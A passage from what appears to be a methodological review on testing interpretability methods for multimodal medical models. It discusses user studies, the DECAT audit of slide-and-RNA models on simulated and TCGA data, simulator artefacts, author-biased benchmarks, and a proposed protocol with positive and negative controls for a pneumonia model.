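Sadanandan and Behzadan also included ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls, but these are less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper stresses that no method for the vision-language models put more than 22% of its weight inside radiologists' outlines, yet the figure for one of the classifiers was 20.9%. Low overlap with experts' marks therefore does not distinguish the models that failed the audit from this classifier, which was supposed to pass.

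### Predicting the model and finding its errors

User studies test explanations by what people can do with them. An early multimodal example tested *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a tool that displays the importance of each input part, interactions between modalities, and the internal features behind a prediction, along with other examples that activate the same features. In the main study, 15 people tried to predict a model's output from these displays on 20 examples per dataset. Three people used each of the five versions of the tool.

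| Task | Importance only | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Film genres | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sentiment in videos | 71.7% | 100% |

Six more people tested two other versions of the tool on the image questions, and both versions did worse than the full tool. The results support the claim that the extra displays help people predict the model's output for the example in front of them. They are weaker evidence that people understood how the model works, because a display can reveal the answer. In the sentiment task, accuracy reached 100% as soon as people saw similar examples, which may simply have had the same sentiment. A harder test would ask people to predict the model's output for a new or edited input. In later tests on the grid questions described above, a gradient-based version of MultiViz performed poorly even at locating the relevant objects.

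Liang, Lyu and colleagues also asked 15 people to name what internal features represent and 10 people to sort a model's errors. The categories were errors in perceiving one modality, in combining the modalities and in making the final prediction. Neither task had reference answers, so the researchers measured agreement between participants. For errors on questions about images, agreement was 0.14 without the tool and 0.60 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But people who look at the same misleading display may agree on a wrong answer.

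The paper's own debugging example suggests that this can happen. Participants noticed that two internal features linked to errors both concerned colour, and the model was only 5.5% accurate when blue was the correct or predicted answer. The researchers traced this to a bug in widely used software that swapped the image's red and blue channels. Finding a real bug is stronger evidence for the tool than an agreement score. But although the tool correctly led the researchers to colour, it also led them to place the error at the final prediction and say that perception was working, when the image was already wrong before the model received it.

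### Whether explanations improve decisions

Doctors need explanations that help them decide when to follow the model. In a preregistered study, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. Every X-ray had a suggested finding, and 70% of the suggestions were correct. The suggestion came with a heat map for 20 of the X-rays, a written explanation for 20, both for 20 and neither for 20.

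Overall, no type of explanation significantly changed accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also saw a heat map, because they were more likely to accept the error. Participants nevertheless ranked written explanations first and heat maps last.

Three radiologists had also rated whether each explanation was medically correct. When good explanations came with correct suggestions and poor explanations with wrong ones, text combined with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. In the opposite cases, such as a convincing explanation for a wrong finding, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A hospital cannot show explanations only when they help, because it would have to know in advance which suggestions were right.

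Newer studies give little reason to expect a general benefit. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated eight kinds of explanation. They rated a box on the X-ray combined with a written report highest for understandability, completeness, speed and practical use. Half of the AI's diagnoses in the test were wrong, and even with this format, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

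Other studies test a whole system, so they cannot isolate the effect of explanations. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight kidney specialists were 72.5% accurate with an AI assistant that supplied both predictions and explanations, and 62.5% accurate without it. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Accuracy rose among the five senior doctors and fell among the three junior ones. This is the opposite of an earlier finding, cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), that less experienced clinicians benefit most from explanations.

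Telling users how well an explanation matches the image may help them more than the explanation itself. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a vision-language model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user would have to. Some participants also saw a quality score based on whether the details in the explanation were in the image, as judged by a second AI model, and whether they ruled out other answers. The score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them less likely to believe wrong answers. Because it measures whether the explanation is true of the image, an explanation could score highly even if the model had reached its answer in some other way.

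## Whether synthetic results carry over to real data

Researchers can measure a method's error rate on synthetic data, but they need its error rate on real data. To learn whether the two agree, they have to run the same method on both, and few have done so. In one discouraging comparison, described earlier, a method for recovering hidden variables did far worse on real images of a light tunnel than on simulated ones.

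Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, provide a more detailed comparison. All of them work for the drug company AstraZeneca. Their procedure, DECAT, examines models that combine microscope slides of tumours with gene expression (RNA). For each modality and each prediction task, such as detecting a mutation, it puts the model's signal into one of four categories:

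- **Shared:** both modalities contain the signal, and it is stable across groups of patients.
- **Modality-specific:** the signal is stable, but only one modality contains it.
- **Spurious:** the signal predicts the label but depends on the mix of patients or on artefacts such as a hospital's staining method.
- **Absent:** the embedding does not help to predict the label.

DECAT returns "indeterminate" when the evidence is unclear. The categories matter because a hospital may want to train a model on both slides and RNA, then use it on slides alone. That is reasonable if the signal is shared, but not if only the RNA contains it.

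### How DECAT reaches a verdict

DECAT uses a trained model's embeddings without changing the model. It needs three groups of patients from outside the training data: a reference group and two others, B and C. It then calculates five metrics.

| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Are the slide and RNA embeddings of one patient more alike than those of different patients? |
| Prototype consistency | Is a patient equally close to a typical example in both modalities? |
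| Localization | Does the shared part of the embedding predict the label better than the private part? |
| Transfer | Do classifiers trained separately on the reference group and group B rank the patients in group C similarly? |
| Stability | Do the classifier's scores have the same distribution in groups B and C? |

Random shuffling of patients or labels shows what values each metric would take by chance. The verdict follows in four steps:

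1. DECAT checks agreement between the modalities.
2. It tests whether the embedding predicts the label better than chance. If not, the signal is absent, unless step 4 shows that it is spurious.
3. It uses localization to decide whether the signal is in the shared or the private part.
4. It checks transfer and stability. If the ranking transfers but the scores are unstable, the signal is spurious. If the ranking transfers and the scores are stable, the signal is shared or modality-specific, depending on step 3.

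Any other combination is indeterminate. Prototype consistency does not affect the verdict.

Step 3 works only for factorized models, which produce separate shared and private parts. Entangled models mix these parts in a single embedding per modality, so DECAT skips step 3 for them and treats any stable signal as shared if the two modalities agree.

### Simulated and real tumours

The simulator draws four independent sets of 50 hidden variables for each patient. They represent shared biology, slide-only biology, RNA-only biology and batch effects, such as differences between hospitals. It then mixes them into 1,024 features per modality:

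slide = shared + slide-only + 0.75 × batch + noise

RNA = shared + RNA-only + 0.75 × batch + noise

Each term is a random linear combination of the variables in that set. The experimenter chooses which variables determine the label, so they know the correct verdict. Group B's average batch effect differs from the reference group's, and group C's differs in the same direction by 20% more.

Steiner and colleagues tested two entangled models: CCA, a classical method that finds correlated directions in two datasets, and a model with CLIP-style training. They also tested two factorized models: a simplified version of JIVE, which takes its shared part from CCA, and DisentangledSSL, a neural network that they ran at four strengths of separation. They trained all seven versions on 365 simulated datasets, which gave 2,555 representations and 589,050 verdicts.

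The test on real data used data from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The models were trained on 4,938 of these patients and evaluated on random groups of about 1,347 drawn from the rest.

Nobody knows the correct verdicts for real tumours, so the researchers derived surrogate labels from the models. For shared signal, they took the 50 directions in which CCA found the strongest correlation between slides and RNA, and labelled patients by whether they fell above the median on each. For modality-specific signal, they did the same with 50 directions in the RNA data that remained after JIVE removed the shared part. For absent signal, they used ten random labels.

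| Result | Simulation | TCGA |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal detected, entangled models | 95–98% | 97–98% |
| Absent signal recognised, all models | 94–97% | 94–96% |
| Modality-specific signal detected, entangled models | 0% | 0% |
| False claims of shared signal, entangled models | 10–22% | 83–84% |

The first three results carried over to real data, but this was almost guaranteed. DECAT skips the step that would find modality-specific signal in an entangled model, so 0% is expected on any data. The rate for absent signal mostly reflects the false alarm rate of the significance tests, which is about 5%.

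The 97–98% for shared signal, which covers CCA, JIVE and CLIP, applies only to the strongest of the 50 CCA directions, and detection was worse for weaker ones. The label is one coordinate of CCA's embedding, split at the median, and JIVE has the same shared part, so a simple classifier can easily recover the label from either embedding. Steiner and colleagues therefore call these labels calibration controls rather than independent tests. CLIP's result is more informative because CLIP learned its embedding separately.

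### False claims of shared signal

The rate of false claims rose from 10–22% in simulation to 83–84% on TCGA, which could make any single verdict of "shared" much less convincing. However, the two figures average over different mixes of labels. The models rarely err on labels without signal, which made up 43% of the simulated cases but only about 9% of the labels on TCGA (10 of 110).

The confounded labels are a bigger problem. Steiner and colleagues reuse the CCA labels for these cases but count "spurious" as the correct verdict, because the labels are closely tied to cancer type. A verdict of "shared" on a CCA label therefore counts as a success in one calculation and an error in the other. The verdict was "shared" in 94% of the confounded cases for CCA and 92% for CLIP. The researchers acknowledge that DECAT could not have detected the confounding, since randomly drawn groups all have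 about the same mix of cancer types.

The simulator produces a similar failure when its patient groups are equally uninformative. In the main simulation, groups B and C differed in the same batch effect that influenced the confounded label. In another version, they differed in a random direction. The table shows how often DECAT classified a confounded signal as shared.

| Models | Simulation, relevant shift | Simulation, random shift | TCGA, random groups |
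|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 22% | 72% | 92–94% |
| JIVE | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| DisentangledSSL, two stronger settings | 0% | 0% | 19–21% |

For entangled models, much of the rise therefore comes from how the researchers chose the patient groups, not from a difference between simulated and real tumours. The simulation failed more clearly for the factorized models, because there was no sign in its results that they would produce false claims.

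Steiner and colleagues attribute this failure to the simulator's assumption that biology and batch effects are independent. In TCGA, kidney and breast tumours differ both under the microscope and in gene expression, so cancer type is a form of shared biology. Whether a prediction based on cancer type is spurious depends on how it is used. It would mislead a doctor who wants to compare two breast tumours, but it could help one who wants to know where a tumour started.

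Factorized models still made almost no false claims when the researchers passed the simulated variables through random neural networks instead of mixing them linearly. But the models detected less modality-specific signal, 13% instead of 31%, which is consistent with the many indeterminate verdicts on TCGA.

The errors on RNA-only labels are the best evidence of a real increase in errors. Given the other rates, an overall rate of 83–84% implies that well over three-quarters of these labels were called shared for entangled models, while the simulated rates imply about half for CCA and a sixth for CLIP. Steiner and colleagues call these errors unambiguous, which is too strong. JIVE removes only the strongest linear relations between RNA and slides, so a nonlinear model such as CLIP could have found a genuine link in what was left. Trying to predict the RNA-only labels from the slides would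 help to settle this.

### Settings that worked only in simulation

DisentangledSSL has a parameter that controls how strongly training separates the shared and private parts. In the simulation, weaker settings made DECAT better at detecting modality-specific signal. When the signal was at least moderately strong, its detection rate ranged from 22% to 94% across the four settings.

On TCGA, the two weaker settings detected none, while the two stronger ones detected 92–100%, although this seems to apply only to the strongest RNA-only labels. Across all 50 labels and both modalities, 76–79% of the stronger settings' verdicts were indeterminate.

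A researcher who chose a setting using the simulation would therefore have picked one that found nothing on TCGA. Steiner and colleagues now recommend the stronger settings as a default, but not as the best choice everywhere. Their recommendation depends on labels derived from JIVE, so it needs checking against modality-specific signals that biologists have established independently.

### Tumour mutation burden, TP53 and age

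The researchers also used three labels that do not come from the models: tumour mutation burden (the number of mutations per million DNA letters), mutation of the gene *TP53*, and age at diagnosis. Cancer type explains 44%, 34% and 27% of their variation, respectively, so a model could predict each label partly by recognising the type of cancer.

Steiner and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When they compared only patients with the same cancer type, CLIP's AUROC was lower by 0.24 for mutation burden, 0.06 for *TP53* and 0.08 for age.

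To test whether DECAT would detect the problem without knowing the cancer types, the researchers gradually raised the share of extreme patients in group C. These were patients in the top quarter for mutation burden or age, or in the top tenth for *TP53* classifier score. DECAT flagged all three labels as spurious. The flag rate levelled off when extreme patients made up about 40% of group C for mutation burden, 50% for *TP53* and 80% for age.

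In a broader test, they applied steps 2 and 4 to five networks that use only slides and to 16 genes whose mutations drive cancer. For each network, they compared how often DECAT flagged a gene with how much AUROC dropped within cancer types. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.94.

This is better evidence than the surrogate labels, but it concerns only the "spurious" verdict, and the design makes that verdict likely even for a sound classifier. A classifier could predict a label perfectly from real biology and still receive it. Group B has a typical mix of patients, while group C contains only those with scores in the upper half. On a scale where the reference group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 in group B and 0.75 in group C. The stability metric, which measures the distance between the two distributions, is therefore 0.25, far more than chance would produce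 with about 300 patients in group C. DECAT would then classify the signal as spurious, as long as the ranking transfers.

The flag rate therefore depends partly on how well a classifier works. The fall in AUROC does too, because a classifier that starts at 0.55 can lose only 0.05 before it reaches chance. This shared dependence may explain some of the correlation across genes.

Results within breast cancer support this concern. Across labels and networks, flag rates correlated with the classifiers' AUROC (0.67). Two networks, CONCH and UNI, lost similar amounts of AUROC for *TP53* in patients without oestrogen receptors (0.13 and 0.15), but DECAT flagged CONCH in up to 68% of random splits and always returned "indeterminate" for UNI. A useful negative control would be a label that the networks predict equally well but that is unrelated to cancer type or any other confounder.

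### Artefacts of the generator

DECAT's simulator omits a dependence that exists in real tumours. Simulators can also contain regularities that real data lack, and a method may score well by exploiting them. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) describes an example from causal discovery, the task of inferring from data which variables affect which.

Suppose X1 affects X2 and X2 affects X3. X1 is noise with a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, because noise accumulates along the chain. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

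In simulated benchmarks, variance often increases from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. The share averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice, but was only 0.57 in real data on protein signalling, where chance would give 0.5. Variance in real data also depends on the choice of units, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000.

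The researchers then built a deliberately naive method, which sorts variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. On the simulated data, it matched two leading methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When every variable was rescaled to the same variance, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did much worse. On the real protein data, the methods did not show the consistent pattern seen in simulation.

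Rescaling leaves some clues to the causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between X1 and X2 and 0.82 between X2 and X3, both before and after rescaling. Guessing the direction by assuming that correlations grow along it can therefore still do better than chance.

Tests of interpretability methods can have similar flaws, and the tightly clustered shared variables in the LatentVerse simulator may be one. A naive baseline that uses only the suspected flaw, like the one Reisach and colleagues wrote, can reveal the problem. If the baseline does as well as the proposed method, the test provides no evidence that the method does anything more sophisticated.

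### Authors who test their own methods

A method may also do better on synthetic data because the same people designed both the method and the generator. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) found that papers often reported their new method to be better than existing ones, but never worse. It explains that this can happen when researchers look for datasets on which their method wins, choose settings that increase its lead, or keep adjusting it to the datasets they use during development.

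Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, estimated the size of the effect for methods that prepare DNA methylation data for analysis. They looked for pairs of methods compared both in the paper that introduced the newer one and in later papers by other researchers. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introductory papers, but only 64.3% of 77 later comparisons. Newer methods were therefore better on average, but by less than their authors suggested. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the newer methods, and overlap between studies made it impossible to calculate confidence intervals.

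In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods and evaluated each method on the test designed for the other in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse than they had on their own tests.

One pair of methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, identifies genes whose activity differs between two conditions. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of the 15 simulated settings designed for it, but last in 17 of the 24 designed for MBCdeg. MBCdeg ranked last in 10 of the 15 SFMEB settings. Changing the competing methods made little difference, so the rankings changed mainly because the data did.

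The other pair, PINSPlus and NEMO, shows that using real data is not enough to prevent the problem. Both methods use three kinds of molecular data from TCGA to divide patients into cancer subtypes. PINSPlus was clearly the best of four methods on its own team's 34 datasets, judged by whether the subtypes differed in survival. It was among the worst on NEMO's ten datasets, although the 34 had covered the same cancer types. PINSPlus had found significant differences in its own team's versions of nine of those ten datasets, so Nießl and colleagues mainly attribute the discrepancy to differences in how the two teams prepared the data.

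NEMO performed well on the other team's test. The NEMO team had evaluated it using the design of an earlier comparison study, which left them less freedom to favour it.

SFMEB clearly beat its competitors in five of MBCdeg's settings, where many genes differed and most of them changed in the same direction. Its developers may have tested it on the kind of data they had in mind, so these results don't necessarily mean that developers chose their tests unfairly. The experiment covered only four methods, too few to show how common such reversals are.

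Even neutral researchers can get different rankings from the same results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 survival prediction methods on 18 cancer datasets. The rankings varied with the choice of datasets and accuracy measure, how failed runs were handled and how results were averaged.

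InterSHAP, InTense, LatentVerse and DECAT were all tested on synthetic data designed by their own developers. The percentages from molecular biology may not apply to them, but the incentives are the same. Belsare and colleagues tested InterSHAP on their grid questions and judged it much less favourably than its developers had. But people who introduce a benchmark also have an incentive, because a benchmark attracts more attention if existing methods fail it. Several of the failures Belsare and colleagues reported had other possible explanations.

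*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2019) recommends that researchers running a neutral comparison either be about equally familiar with every method or involve the methods' developers so that each method runs under the best conditions.

### Rankings on synthetic and natural data

A direct way to test whether synthetic results carry over would be to rank the same interpretability methods on synthetic and real data and correlate the rankings. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would need more than a handful of methods, because two random rankings of four methods agree perfectly one time in 24.

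Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, come closest to testing whether synthetic results carry over to real data. They made a synthetic copy of a dataset in which 11 chemical measurements predict wine quality. The copy has normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real ones, and each synthetic wine gets its quality from the most similar real wines. They trained one model on the real data and one on the copy, then applied the same attribution methods to both models on real wines. The attributions differed little, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the copy is a good substitute for evaluating explanations.

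This test shows that a method gives similar explanations for the two models, but not that the explanations are correct or that a ranking of methods would carry over. A method that assigned the same attributions to every wine would pass.

Comparing rankings would also require a score that works on both kinds of data. Several of the scores Liu and colleagues use depend on the exact distribution of the features, which they know for their synthetic copy but not for the real wines. Replacing these scores with others could change the ranking even if the data stayed the same. For example, on the synthetic wines, SHAPR had the highest correlation with the true Shapley values (0.945) but came last, below random attributions, on a test that removes the highest-ranked features and retrains the model.

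DECAT includes a small test of whether synthetic results carry over to real data, because DisentangledSSL's four settings are in effect four versions of one method. The weaker settings detected modality-specific signal better in simulation, but the stronger settings did better on real data from TCGA.

### Rejecting methods without certifying them

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that the tests only need to eliminate bad methods. Liu and colleagues concede that there is "almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real-world datasets" and present their library as a way to find failures before trials with people. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument when they call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. On this view, it does not matter if the method that ranks first on synthetic data ranks only third on real data, as long as methods that fail on synthetic data would also fail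 on real data.

The reversal in DisentangledSSL's settings is also a problem for this argument, because a low score, like a high one, can be specific to a simulator. A researcher who used the simulation to eliminate settings would have dropped the stronger ones, which were the only settings that found any modality-specific signal on TCGA.

Rejecting a method that failed on synthetic data is safer when researchers know why it failed and can show that the cause would also be present in real data. DECAT cannot find modality-specific signal in CCA or CLIP because their embeddings have no separate private part, which is also true when the data come from real tumours. InTense's original fault came from features that are constant within a modality, and any network can learn such features. A low detection rate without a known cause is a weaker reason to reject a method, because it may depend on the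 strength of the simulated signal, the number of patients or the way the simulator mixes its variables.

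## What a study on real data would have to show

Biostatisticians, who also test new methods mainly on simulated data, have described what should come next. Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2022), in *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, divide the testing of a method into four phases, modelled on drug trials. In phase I, researchers show that the method works in theory. In phase II, they try it on a few simulated scenarios or an illustrative dataset. In phase III, they compare it with other methods across many simulated settings and several real datasets. By phase IV, they know when to use it and when to avoid it. Heinze and colleagues checked a volume of each of four journals and found few phase IV papers. By their standard, InterSHAP, InTense and LatentVerse are in phase II.

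*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) asks researchers to state five things about a simulation: its aims, how it generates data, the quantity to estimate, the methods compared and the measures of performance. Nobody can state how real data arose, but researchers can still decide the other four before they start.

### The claim and its predictions

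A study has to state whether its claim is about the model or the world, because different evidence counts against each. The claim that the model uses the cloudy patch in the lower lung is false if changing the patch never changes the output. The claim that a cloudy patch together with a fever indicates pneumonia could still be true of patients, even if this model never learned it.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim a test is used to support, and that the evidence required grows with the distance between what researchers measured and what they claim. If a heat map correctly finds a hospital tag, that is fair evidence that the method would find other small, sharp objects, but weak evidence that it would find a faint change across both lungs.

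*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a feature is associated with an output, that changing the feature changes the output on average, and that changing it would have altered the output in one particular case. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. Researchers seldom state the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on those assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers supported the same conclusion, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

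Researchers should write down their predictions and thresholds before they see any explanations, because people can usually find a reason why a heat map makes sense. Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, go further and propose revealing a result only if its analysis has passed checks set in advance. They tried this on comparisons of blood-pressure drugs in nine health databases, using 11,716 analyses in which the drugs should not have differed. Only 13.9% passed. Average systematic error was 0.38 on a log scale across all analyses and zero among those that passed. Part of this improvement was expected, because one check limited the error estimated from a similar set of analyses.

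### Positive and negative controls

A study on hospital data needs a positive control, because without one, a method's failure to find an effect could mean either that there was none or that the method could not detect it. The study also needs a negative control to check whether the method finds effects where there are none.

A negative control must be subject to the same confounding as the result of interest, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026), a guide for epidemiologists. Shuffled labels do not meet this condition, because shuffling breaks every link between patients and labels, including the misleading ones. On real tumours, DECAT nearly always identified random labels but still often falsely reported shared signal for some models. A study with only shuffled labels as controls would have missed these false reports.

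A method that looks for shared signal also needs negative controls in which only one modality contains a real signal. The make of the X-ray machine can be a poor control, even though doctors don't mention it in their notes. If each hospital has its own machines and its own writing style, the notes also predict the make. A safer control would be a mark added to the left or right side of each X-ray, with the side chosen by coin toss.

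A study also needs more than one control. *Negative controls* (2023) warns that two opposing biases can cancel out, making a control appear to show no bias, and that a control can fail because of a bias that does not affect the main result.

### Changing the reported feature

A feature can correlate with a prediction without influencing it, so researchers have to change the feature, usually in more than one way, and measure what happens to the output.

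In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models for the speed of a droplet filmed next to a ruler. The answer depends on how far the droplet moves in pixels, how many millimetres each pixel covers, and the frame rate. The reported speed should double if the researchers relabel the ruler so that each pixel covers twice the distance, and stay the same if they enlarge the whole picture. A model that always gives the same number passes the second test and fails the first in the same way as a model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler.

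For models whose output is a product of powers of the inputs, Khanbayov and colleagues prove that finding out which of *n* inputs a model uses takes at least *n* independent changes, and that making one change larger cannot make up for a missing one. They could not distinguish any of the three models they tested from the same model instructed to ignore the video.

If a model takes a scan and a note, researchers have to change each one separately. To measure an interaction between them, they also have to change both at once, because the four-term difference is calculated from the model's outputs with neither input changed, only the scan changed, only the note changed, and both changed.

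If a model can get its answer from either modality, as one of the copy models could, the explanations "it used the scan" and "it used the note" may both pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting both explanations when the available tests cannot distinguish between them.

### Random explanations and simple baselines

An interpretability method has to beat random highlighting, because any method that highlights something will sometimes highlight the right thing. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, found that established methods do not always beat it. They used intensive-care and hospital records to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes, with three models for each task. They scored explanations by removing features ranked as important or unimportant.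 DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random explanations in three of the nine combinations of model and task, while integrated gradients and SHAP did better in all nine. Removal tests have known weaknesses, so doing worse than random does not prove that an explanation is wrong, but it leaves no reason to rely on it.

The right baseline depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar problem in BERT, a language model. Simple classifiers using the activity of any single layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information is probably in the words themselves and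 survives passing through a random network. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT learned in training.

### Other hospitals and training runs

An explanation can fit one dataset by coincidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which the doctors and the men are the same people. A neuron that responds to doctors then looks the same as one that responds to men. In medicine, if one hospital treats the sickest patients, a feature that detects the hospital may look like one that detects severe illness. Data from a hospital with a different mix of patients could distinguish the two.

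The other hospital does not always need to supply many patients. When Steiner and colleagues kept their two reference groups at full size, DECAT reliably flagged the confounding in tumour mutation burden with only about 50 patients in the third group. With three groups of equal size, it needed about 500 in each.

Researchers also need several training runs and more than one type of model. Analysing a thousand patients with one trained network still tests only one outcome of training. In the study by Fan and colleagues, all three cases where DeepLIFT did worse than random explanations were on models with attention, so testing only the model without attention would have missed them. Researchers should then report how much their results vary. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates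 or statistical tests to compare results.

### Error rates on real data

Suppose a method examines 200 signals, of which two modalities share 100, and detects 97% of the shared ones. The table shows how reliable its reports would be at two false-claim rates. These rates are close to those of DECAT with an entangled model in simulation and on real tumours.

| | False-claim rate of 22% | False-claim rate of 84% |
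|---|---|---|
| Shared signals reported as shared | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Other signals reported as shared | 22 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Reports of shared signal that are right | 97 of 119 (82%) | 97 of 181 (54%) |

If half of the signals are shared, someone who relied on the simulation would expect a report of shared signal to be right about four times in five. At the higher rate, the report would be right only slightly more than half the time, so it would add almost nothing. If only a tenth of the signals were shared, a report would be right 33% of the time at the simulation's rate and 11% at the higher rate. Nobody knows the true proportion in hospital data, so a study should give results for several possible proportions.

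Researchers can estimate the false-claim rate from negative controls, but a precise estimate requires many of them. Suppose a method makes no false claims on 30 independent controls. If its true false-claim rate were 10%, the probability of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 10%. A method with a rate of 5% would pass all 30 controls about one time in five.

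For reports of shared signal to be right 95% of the time in the first example, the false-claim rate would have to be about 5%, since 97/(97 + 5) = 0.95. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 independent controls of the relevant kind, with no false claims. Fifty-nine shuffles of one hospital's labels would not be enough, because they all use the same patients and don't measure how often the method mistakes a signal in one modality for a shared one.

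Researchers can use positive controls to estimate the other error rate, the share of real effects that the method misses. Epidemiologists already use the errors on both positive and negative controls to adjust the confidence intervals of their main results, as *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022) describes.

### Cases where the method should abstain

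When a question can't be answered from the available data, a method should report the answer as indeterminate. Steiner and colleagues included such cases in their simulation. DECAT returned "indeterminate" for 90% to 95% of them when the models were factorized, but gave a confident wrong answer for more than 90% when they were entangled.

A study has to report how often the method abstains, because abstaining can make it look more accurate than it is. On real tumours, DECAT returned "indeterminate" in 4% to 5% of cases for entangled models and 51% to 69% for DisentangledSSL. If a method answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, it is 90% accurate on the questions it answers but has correctly answered only 36% of all 100. That may be acceptable for a researcher looking for leads, but not for a hospital that needs an answer for every patient.

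### A protocol for scans and notes

Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and an admission note. According to an interpretability method, the model combines a cloudy patch in the lower lung with a mention of fever in many patients. The researchers develop their procedure on data from one hospital and save data from two others for testing.

Before the analysis, the researchers state that their claim is about the model. They predict that the patch and the fever together will raise the probability by at least 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. They publish this threshold and their rules for excluding patients and for counting "cannot tell". As Heinze and colleagues suggest, one team prepares the controls, a second runs the method without knowing which model is which, and a third scores the results.

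**Positive control.** The first team adds a small hospital tag to some X-rays and trains a copy of the model on data where 90% of tagged patients have pneumonia. It then adds the tag to new X-rays and removes it from others. If the predicted probability of pneumonia rises when the tag is added and falls when it is removed, the model uses the tag, and the method must report that. The team trains another copy on X-rays tagged at random. If adding the tag to new X-rays has no effect on this copy, the method must not report the tag, even though it is just as visible.

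**Negative control.** The team trains 20 more copies of the model on labels shuffled among all patients. The method's interaction score should be higher for the real model than for all 20 copies, which would give a p-value of (1 + 0)/(20 + 1), or 0.048. If it isn't, the score would not be evidence that the real model has learned anything about pneumonia. The method could still be describing the models correctly, because a network can learn to combine features from noise, as one did on the random XOR data.

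The team also shuffles labels only within each hospital. Each hospital keeps its pneumonia rate, so the hospital still predicts the label but the patient's illness no longer does. If a method gives the cloudy patch as much weight as before, it is probably highlighting what looks medically important. The patch may keep a little weight if it is more common at one hospital.

**Intervention.** For patients with a later, clear X-ray, the researchers swap the two images and edit the mention of fever in the note. They also swap pairs of clear X-rays, to check that changes in position or equipment don't have the same effect. Invented averages for the four versions might look like this:

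| X-ray | Note | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | Fever | 0.90 |
| Cloudy patch | No fever | 0.60 |
| Clear | Fever | 0.50 |
| Clear | No fever | 0.40 |

The interaction is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.20, which is above the threshold. An additive model would give 0.70 in the first row.

As baselines, the researchers repeat the edits on randomly chosen features and compare the method with a rule that names "cloudy patch and fever" for every patient without examining the model. A doctor could write that rule from a textbook. To be useful for individual patients, the method has to be better than the rule at predicting for which patients the model's output will change.

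Finally, the researchers repeat every step at the other two hospitals with several training seeds. They report missed effects, false alarms and abstentions separately for each hospital.

Even if every step succeeds, the researchers have learned only about the model. To claim that the combination matters in patients, they would have to show, for example, that a well-tuned additive model predicts pneumonia less accurately than the model does at all three hospitals, and rule out differences in how doctors record fever as the explanation.

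### Results that would count against the method

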